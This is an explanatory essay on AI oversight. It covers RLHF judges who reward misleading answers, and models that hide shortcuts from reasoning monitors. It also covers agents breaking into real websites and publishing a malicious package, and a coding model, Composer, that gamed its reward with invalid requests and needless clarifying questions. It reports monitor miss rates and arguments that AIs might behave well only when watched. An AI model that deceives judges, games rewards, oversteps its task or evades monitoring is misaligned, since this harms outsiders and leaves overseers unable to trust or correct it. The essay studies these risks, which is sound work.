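The made-up installer from earlier shows why. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If the judge knows that a policy hides every error, a silent log means success with probability 0.1, so the judge scores it 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5. If the judge knows that a policy shows every error, a silent log means certain success and scores 4. The second policy averages 0.4 over all its attempts, so the ideal judge correctly prefers it. A judge who is equally suspicious of every silent log cannot score both policies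 correctly, because the chance that a silent log means success depends on the policy that produced it.

Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, but getting closer to them helps. The more accurate a judge's beliefs about what the policy does, the less the policy can gain from appearances, and it can gain nothing this way if the judge sees everything relevant. An attentive person can update their beliefs as the policy changes, but a reward model reproduces the beliefs people had when they made their comparisons. If the policy later starts to hide more errors, the reward model will keep scoring silent logs as before until someone collects new comparisons.

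### When judges reward means as if they were ends

Even when a person can see everything they are judging, an AI can learn the wrong lesson from their choices if it misinterprets the reasons for them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an AI assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

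People who compare short clips of behaviour face the same choice as Alice. Suppose a game requires the player to climb a ladder to reach a key. One clip ends with the player near the top and the other with the player at the bottom. A sensible judge prefers the first, because that player is closer to the key. The usual algorithm assumes that the judge scored only what the clips contained, so it learns that standing on the ladder is good in itself.

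Marklund and colleagues model a judge who scores a clip by adding its rewards to the value of the position where it ends. That value is how much better than average things will go from there if the player plays well. The researchers prove that the learned reward equals this value plus a constant when the clips show single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the positions. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

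Developers often reward useful steps deliberately to speed up learning, but the paper gives a three-state example in which mixing in even a little of this reward ruins the result. An agent waits in a common state worth 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone worth −1, where it can stay for any length of time, and then to the goal, worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, it has to go back and wait again.

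Let M be 103, and let each attempt to leave the common state succeed one time in a hundred. A full circuit then takes 102 steps on average and earns 103 − 1 = 102, or 1 per step. The stepping stone's value is 100 above the common state's, because the goal is next. If the learned reward is 94% true reward and 6% value, staying on the stepping stone earns a learned reward of 0.94 × (−1) + 0.06 × 100, or about 5 per step, while going round the circuit earns about 1.06. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

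Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the learned reward, however small, the agent gets stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They trace the danger to the combination of rare chances to reach the valuable state and the ability to stay indefinitely in a nearby state that is promising but worthless in itself.

The ladder example comes from a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns from transcripts in which a good session gets the patient to resist a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist gets more reward if it keeps arranging one-minute successes and never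 builds up to longer ones.

The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues say its maker would notice and repair that fault, though another might take its place. They also say that their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real learned rewards, and that their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example. The outcome also depends on how people give feedback. If judges score each action against the best one available, idling on the ladder scores badly and the best policy stays the best. Marklund and colleagues credit this result to Knox and colleagues, who also found that agents did poorly in practice when the learned reward only approximated such scores.

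To solve this problem, the training algorithm has to account for people looking ahead. Giving the judge more information does not help, because the judge in these examples already sees the whole clip and is right that the ladder leads to the key.

### Experiments with judges who are short of time

Some experiments have used artificial judges that could not see everything. Lang and Forré describe one by Cloud and colleagues in which the overseer could tell that an agent had reached a goal, but not whether the goal was a diamond or a ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model edited a file where the evaluator could not see it, making an unfinished checklist look complete. These results show that feedback from a judge with a blind spot can teach unwanted behaviour, but the researchers built the blind spot into the set-up.

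*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would lead a model to mislead real people without anyone intending it to. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem.

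For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one built from general chat preferences and the other from people's ratings of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. For 250 questions per task, both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

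| Task and reward | Change in people's approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | People's overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

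The models' real accuracy barely improved. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the judges gave up trying to follow it and relied on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The judges did make an effort, spending slightly longer on these programs and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' wrong outputs misled judges much less often.

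Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received the passage, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to settle the question. Each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The models could hardly have learned to answer correctly from this training, which rewarded them for sounding convincing.

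Chandna and colleagues gave both the reading model and the general reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the reading model reason before answering. When they retrained the reading model with that reward model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. The reward rose with accuracy, so this time a higher reward reflected better answers.

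They blame the misleading behaviour in the original entirely on the missing text, but one of their own tests complicates this. When they kept the new model and the reasoning step but cut the text again, the model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the new model or the reasoning step was apparently enough to remove the original pattern, though they did not test the two changes separately. They also reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human judges.

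The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write dense, hard-to-read code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. Nobody seems to have settled the question by rerunning the experiment.

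In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that cutting off long inputs is common outside the richest laboratories, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

The experiment is therefore best read as a test of an extreme case, in which the judge that supplied the reward could not see the passage at all. The model learned to produce arguments that look good to someone who has not read the passage, much as G_obs predicts. The experiment is weak evidence about what happens when the judge can see the source and the model can find the right answer. The retrained model suggests that honest work may be the easier way to get a high score under those conditions. The theory identifies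 the policy with the highest apparent return, but real training stops well short of it and tends to reinforce whatever improves the score soonest.

### An accident in a real product

Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback can reward misleading behaviour, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on the reactions of users rather than paid annotators. In a well-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with people.

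OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had given good results, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users could read the whole of each answer they rated, but someone who asks whether to leave a job can't know when they click how the advice will turn out, while encouragement is pleasant immediately.

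A penalty can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

This resembles the installer's choice between a visible error and a silent log, because the model is penalised for mentioning a shortcut but not for staying silent about it. Someone who monitored such a model only by reading its reasoning might think it had improved a lot.

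## How does oversight in live use differ from oversight in training?

In training, a developer can run the same situation again. If an agent deletes the wrong files in a disposable copy of a database, an engineer can restore the copy, give the deletion a low score and repeat the task a thousand times. If the agent deletes a customer's files in live use, the customer loses work, and the developer may not find out for weeks. The table compares a sealed training environment with ordinary live use.

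| Point of comparison | Training in a sealed environment | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo or replay an action? | Yes, engineers can reset the environment and run the task again | They can replay the log in a copy, but an email, payment or upload has already gone out |
| Does anyone know the correct answer? | Often, because developers choose tasks that have one | Usually not at the time, though results may reveal it later |
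| What share of actions does anyone check? | A grader scores every episode, but people read very few | Software may scan everything, but people read very few |
| How long does detection take? | Almost no time for faults the grader tests for, and possibly forever for others | Anything from a moment before the action to many months after it |
| Does a finding change the model's weights? | Yes, the score changes them automatically | Only if the developer trains on it |
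| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the developer, in wasted computing | Users, and outsiders who may not know the system exists |

Training looks better for oversight on nearly every point, but only for faults the grader can detect. Anthropic later searched its training records for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then argues itself into breaking it. Across five models, an automatic classifier flagged mild cases in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. All those episodes had scores, but Anthropic had not been tracking the behaviour. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, the model had reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing.

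### How many harmful actions come before a correction

The number of harmful actions that happen before a fix depends on both the share of actions people check and how long the developer takes to respond. Suppose an AI service takes a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful actions a day. If people review a random 2% of all actions, they see two harmful ones a day on average. If they recognise half of those, they catch one a day. The developer then has to work out what happened and release a fix. If that takes 60 days, about 6,000 more harmful actions happen in the meantime.

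Let N be the number of actions a day, h the harmful share, r the share reviewed, d the share of reviewed harms that people recognise, and T the days from a catch to a correction. Each harmful action has a probability r × d of being caught, here 1%. The average number of harmful actions before the correction is therefore

1/(r × d) + N × h × T = 100 + 6,000.

In this service, nearly all the harm comes after reviewers first catch a harmful action. Doubling the review rate to 4% prevents only about 50 harmful actions, while cutting the response time to 30 days prevents 3,000. In a service with 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, about 100 harmful actions come before the first catch and 60 after it. Extra reviewers would help more there than a faster response.

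Reviewers catch more harmful actions if software chooses what they read. If the 2% it selects contains half of the harmful actions, reviewers see 50 of them a day and recognise 25. Anthropic already uses this kind of selection to decide which of its agents' transcripts people read.

A recognition rate of one half is also a convenient average. Actual rates depend heavily on the kind of harm and on what the monitor reads, so a monitor with a good average can still miss one kind of harm almost every time. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on records of three real break-ins by its models, which had happened in tests where those monitors were not running. One monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool, would have stopped 66% of the actions in one case, 55% in another and 7% in the third. Another, which reads records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions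 when it could also read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Monitors built specifically to block such break-ins as they happen caught them reliably.

### Months between the act and its discovery

The 60 days in the example are not unusually long. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details.

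OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days after that, it emailed the responsible agency at an address for security tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and read the email the next day. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

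The 54-day delay was a failure of detection, since OpenAI went back through its older runs only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before disclosing what it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring would have shortened only the delay in detection.

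OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation". But the agent was acting on the open internet, so for the purposes of oversight this was deployment. The agency's security analysts spent a night investigating a flaw that someone else's experiment had exploited. The case shows that an agent with an ordinary research task can cross a legal boundary, and that a company can hold the record for weeks without anyone knowing what is in it. The case is weak evidence of how often a public product would do the same, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards, and it does not show that training had rewarded break-ins. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

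OpenAI also took a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted for days, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. By then, they said, the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it.

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that incident, and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The search took about a day, so almost all of the three-month delay in finding the earliest break-in passed before anyone looked.

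The search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, among the missed runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. That is reassuring, although a Claude model may overlook the same things as the Claude models it is checking.

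Much smaller actions can also reach the wrong people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, including submitting a sensitive form. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved and called the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

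The model needed no hacking skill to put false information into a murder inquiry, because anyone can submit a web form. The recipient's spam filter was the safeguard that worked. Anthropic could have restored an earlier version of Haiku within minutes, but the tip would still have been in the police's files. One false tip doesn't show how often models do this, or that the model meant to mislead detectives.

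The companies also decide for themselves when to tell the people affected. After Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had attacked a German wiki, OpenAI argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models (Fortune, September 2026). That seems true, but a company does not need an industry standard to warn someone whose server its agent has entered.

### When a model misreads where it is

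Oversight in training assumes that the developers know which setting the model is in, but they did not know this in the four break-ins that Anthropic found. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises.

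The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and kept attacking it. An unreleased research model broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programs are installed. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

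At first, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because it had given them false information and they had apparently believed it. Six weeks later, it withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote.

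The restarts also showed that the research model, which had looked like the best behaved of the three, continued the attack on most of the repeated runs. A live incident happens only once, and a single good outcome may be luck. Being able to replay a log in a copy is therefore valuable even when nobody can undo the original action.

Anthropic's investigation indicates that the models pursued their assigned task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The company found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running. That is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own product, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

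This kind of behaviour also occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), with effects on real people and organisations. Those runs all came from one kind of cybersecurity test without the usual safeguards, so the 21% is not an estimate for any other setting.

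Testing whether newer models are safer is hard. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The improvement may be real, but the developers can't be sure how the models would behave if the evidence suggested the situation was real.

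Testing on the real internet would answer that question better, but it would risk harming more outsiders. Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and the UK institute no longer provides it by default in cybersecurity tests. Both decisions are sensible, but they make the tests less like live use.

### What happens to the model after a catch

A developer who catches a live system doing harm can change only the controls around the model, retrain the model later on what went wrong, or train it continuously on live use. The model can learn from being caught only in the last two cases.

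When a model's weights are frozen in live use, it learns nothing from one episode to the next. The developer can still block a kind of action, withdraw a password or require more approvals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to adjust such controls automatically. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, U. Weaker overseers score the same actions and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious the system is.

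After every action, the method updates the setting:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

Here ℓ is the loss (for instance, 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't), α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and η controls the size of each adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which is how the method holds harm to one action in 20.

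Overman and Bayati prove that, as long as a high enough λ makes the system safe, the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if conditions change in the worst possible way. In coding tests, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate. However, the method works only if the harm is observed. In the made-up service, people catch one harmful action in 100, so if the method kept the harm they catch to 0.1% of actions, the actual rate could be as high as 10%.

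When a model's weights are frozen, last month's test results still apply today. But every copy also keeps any fault, so the controls have to work every time. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 with its coding tool's monitor switched on, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the monitor blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack instead.

Periodic retraining can remove the fault itself. The developer collects the failures it has caught, changes the training, tests the result and releases a new version weeks or months later. The delay lets harm continue, but it also gives people time to examine the new version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both kinds of change after the break-ins, including tighter containment and monitoring around the models and research into how such behaviour arises in training.

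*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, continuously trains its coding model, Composer. The company releases a version of the model to users and turns their reactions into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from these interactions to update the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

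Cursor trains this way because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In comparisons during users' real work, the trained model made modest gains. Its edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said realism also matters because the model can sometimes detect that a training environment is fake, and it behaves differently in training than in live use.

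Composer also found two ways to score well without doing what Cursor wanted. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad examples. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Staff who were monitoring how often the model edited code saw the rate falling and changed the reward.

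Continuous training is best at correcting common annoyances. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data, so one catch among a million actions would probably have no noticeable effect. If one catch were enough to correct the model, a five-hour cycle would limit the made-up service to about 21 harmful actions after the catch, far fewer than a 60-day delay would allow. For rare harms, someone still has to investigate. In 60 days Cursor could replace the model up to 288 times, so the investigators' report might describe a version that nobody had used for two months.

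The quality of the correction also depends on what users can see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security hole someone finds next year does not affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That may well help when the result is easy to judge, but otherwise users will be scoring hours of work they did not watch, much like the researchers at Cotra's imaginary company.

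### Correcting only what someone caught

Retraining a system on the harmful actions that reviewers catch can make it look safer than it is. Suppose half of the 100 daily harmful actions in the made-up service are obvious ones that reviewers always recognise, and the other half are subtle ones that they never recognise. The reviewers still catch one a day. The developer trains on these catches and removes the obvious kind. Catches fall from one a day to zero, but 50 harmful actions a day remain.

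The result is worse if training replaces some of the obvious actions with subtle ones. If ten of the 50 become subtle, 60 harmful actions a day remain and reviewers see none of them. This can happen without the model planning it. Composer's invalid requests spread because training discarded the evidence of failure and reinforced whatever avoided a low score.

More capable models might change their behaviour because they are being checked. OpenAI warned in March 2026 that developers turn misbehaviour caught in live use into tests, then improve their models' scores on those tests. This could keep selecting for models that behave well only when they believe someone is watching. Cotra applied a similar argument to an AI that tries to seize control and fails. She expected that giving the attempt a large negative reward, the obvious response, would make the system more patient, so researchers would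 see fewer warning signs. Her argument requires a system that can plan such an attempt and wait for a better chance, and the break-ins of 2026 are not an example of that.

A good reply to this worry is that live use reveals faults nobody thought to test for. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get something done will notice that it isn't done, so each exploit is in effect a bug report. This is convincing when the fault harms the user, but less so for the Medicare breach or the package on PyPI, where the harm fell on outsiders who had no way to give the model a bad rating.

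Even so, Anthropic learned from the break-ins, because its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has now added a kind of cybersecurity exercise it had never set before, which has no permitted solution and mixes signs that the setting is simulated with signs that it is real. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception. Test designers can draw ideas from the collection, but they can't use it to estimate how common such behaviour is, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed and documented.

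There is also some evidence that a fault can lessen without models just learning to pass a particular test. After the break-ins, Anthropic measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated situations, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained those models, so they could hardly have learned to pass this test. The company suspects that broader changes to its training were responsible. The comparison used 60 simulated runs per model and an automatic grader, so it is suggestive at best. Similar evidence will be harder to get from later models, because Anthropic now tests for this behaviour before release, and a low score will mean less once developers have been working to lower it.

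## What can it mean to say that a system maximises reward?

A model that misbehaves less after retraining may have lost the inclination to misbehave, or it may just have learned what scores well. People who suspect the latter often say that the model "maximises reward", but this can mean three different claims, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

As a claim about the algorithm, "the system maximises reward" means that training adjusts the system towards higher reward. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the trained policy acts as if it were pursuing reward, even when that conflicts with the intended task. As a claim about motive, it means that the policy represents reward internally and chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

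In a simple example, a robot picks up litter and a person presses a red button whenever litter goes into the bin. Each press makes the training algorithm strengthen whatever the robot has just done, so the claim about the algorithm is true from the first day. To check the claim about behaviour, someone could leave the button within the robot's reach and see whether it presses the button or carries on collecting litter. Even if it presses the button, the claim about motive needs more evidence, because the robot might have a habit of pressing anything red.

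Researchers disagree about what that further evidence would be. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes two approaches. Some researchers attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour, while others look for the goal as a distinct state inside the model. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that any behaviour fits some goal, since one can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. The claim that a system seeks reward is therefore informative only if it correctly predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has looked at yet.

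### Where the reward enters the calculation

The claim about the algorithm follows from the way it changes the network's weights. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the basis of much of the training described so far, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and θ stands for the weights. After an episode, the algorithm makes this change for the action at each step t:

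new θ = θ + α × Gₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The last term, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable in that situation. The number α sets the general size of the steps. The return, Gₜ, determines how far the weights move in each step and whether the action becomes more or less probable. The return is not an input to the policy, which has already acted by the time the algorithm calculates it.

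Suppose the robot has only one weight, θ, and picks up a piece of litter with probability σ(θ), where σ is the function we used earlier to turn differences in score into probabilities. When θ is 0, the probability is 50% and the direction term for picking up litter is 0.5. With α at 1, a return of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A return of −1 lowers the probability to 38%, and a return of 0 leaves it unchanged. If someone disconnected the button and stopped training after the return of 1, the robot would keep picking up litter 62% of the time.

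On average, these changes move the weights in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. When an episode has a single action, the expected return is the sum of π(a) × G(a) over all actions, and its slope is the sum of G(a) × ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇ log π(a), the slope is the average of G × ∇ log π. The algorithm maximises reward in this sense, though it takes small steps and learns only from actions the policy tries. Developers usually subtract an average from the return first, so that better-than-average actions become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

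### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that many people, including writers of standard textbooks, move from the claim about the algorithm to the other two without noticing. Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, said he had made the same mistake. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does without suggesting that the system enjoys it.

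Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A system could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward, so he was disputing the claim about behaviour as well as the claim about motive.

Turner's example is the litter robot. While it learns, it presumably processes information about litter, and training strengthens computations such as recognising a can and reaching for it. Later the robot finds out what the button does. It has never acted for the sake of button presses, so Turner saw no reason for it to start. One objection is that the robot could have thought about reward from the beginning. Turner replied that a robot trained in a blue room could equally have thought about blue walls. A clever robot that cares about litter would even have a reason to avoid the button,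 because pressing it would train the robot to press it again and collect less litter.

Turner rejected the common objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects systems that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, he argued, but did not produce people who mainly want to pass them on. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the colour yellow did in the gem experiment.

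Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the most reward. Turner pointed out that if the conditions of these theorems held for people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, provided the drug was rewarding enough. Real systems don't explore thoroughly enough for the theorems to apply, and an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

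This argument is convincing against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but weaker as a prediction that they won't appear. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not have strengthened a desire to spread genes. A language model, however, has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed what starting from a language model would change. He also expected intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, but not as their main motive. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from results without learning a model of the world to plan with.

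### Systems that pay attention to reward

Some systems do use an estimate of reward when they act. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches through continuations and favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. A chatbot can do something similar by writing 16 answers, scoring each with a reward model and sending the one with the highest score. The whole system then searches for a high score, even if the network that writes the answers does not. Turner's restriction excludes such systems, but developers can easily build them.

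A model-free algorithm can also produce a policy that keeps track of reward. In a game where the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, a simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling the left lever until further training slowly reverses the habit. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input and trains through many swaps, can learn to switch to whichever lever gives the reward. After a swap, it may pull the wrong lever about five times before changing to the other, even though its weights are frozen.

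The network with a memory acts as if it were pursuing reward, at least within the game. But it follows the payoff shown in its input, so if someone fed it false payoffs, it would follow those. Coding agents are similar. They can often see which tests have failed and try again, but they don't see the reward that is later used to update their weights.

Cotra had a different answer to Turner. She said her claim was about behaviour, and she was agnostic about whether Alex, the system in her story, would value reward for itself. Once Alex can work out which actions would score best, she argued, training will push it to use that ability because doing so raises its reward. Many motives could lead it to do this. Turner objected that neuroscientists know direct brain stimulation is rewarding, yet they don't stimulate their own brains. But the comparison is loose, because neuroscientists don't go through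 millions of training episodes that reward them for working out what a grader wants.

A lot depends on how often dishonesty scores better. Cotra argues that an honest and obedient Alex could at best tie with an Alex that plays for reward, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would score better. She thought this would be very hard to arrange. Composer, the coding model that avoided low scores by making invalid requests, shows that ordinary commercial training does contain situations where misbehaviour scores better. But Composer didn't need to think about reward to do this, since a habit of making invalid requests on hard tasks would have been enough.

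By late 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tests, and people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In December he restated his position, saying that a model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, which is different from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He also warned that there are several reasons a model might write that it should do something "to get higher reward".

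Turner has since given up one of his 2022 arguments, which assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had formed other values, as people do. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could occur early and training could strengthen them. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

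His distinction between cheating on tests and seeking reward is reasonable, but it makes his position narrower than his original definition suggested. At least on that occasion, a model that hard-codes test answers has taken the reward without doing the task. Whether it was seeking reward depends on whether passing the tests counts as reward.

### What "reward" could refer to

Cotra lists three things that Alex might value if it cared about reward: the number that ends up recorded in a data centre belonging to Magma, the company that trains it; certain people entering a high number; and certain people believing that Alex is doing a good job.

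Suppose Alex advises on a widget factory, and an evaluator is impressed and types a score of 9, which the server stores. Alex has succeeded whether it aims to impress her, to get her to type a high score, or to have a high score stored. But if she is impressed and types 6 by mistake, Alex has succeeded only if it aims to impress her. If she types 9 and a software fault stores a 0, Alex has failed only if it aims to have a high score stored. Such errors are rare, so ordinary training gives Alex little reason to settle on one of these aims over the others.

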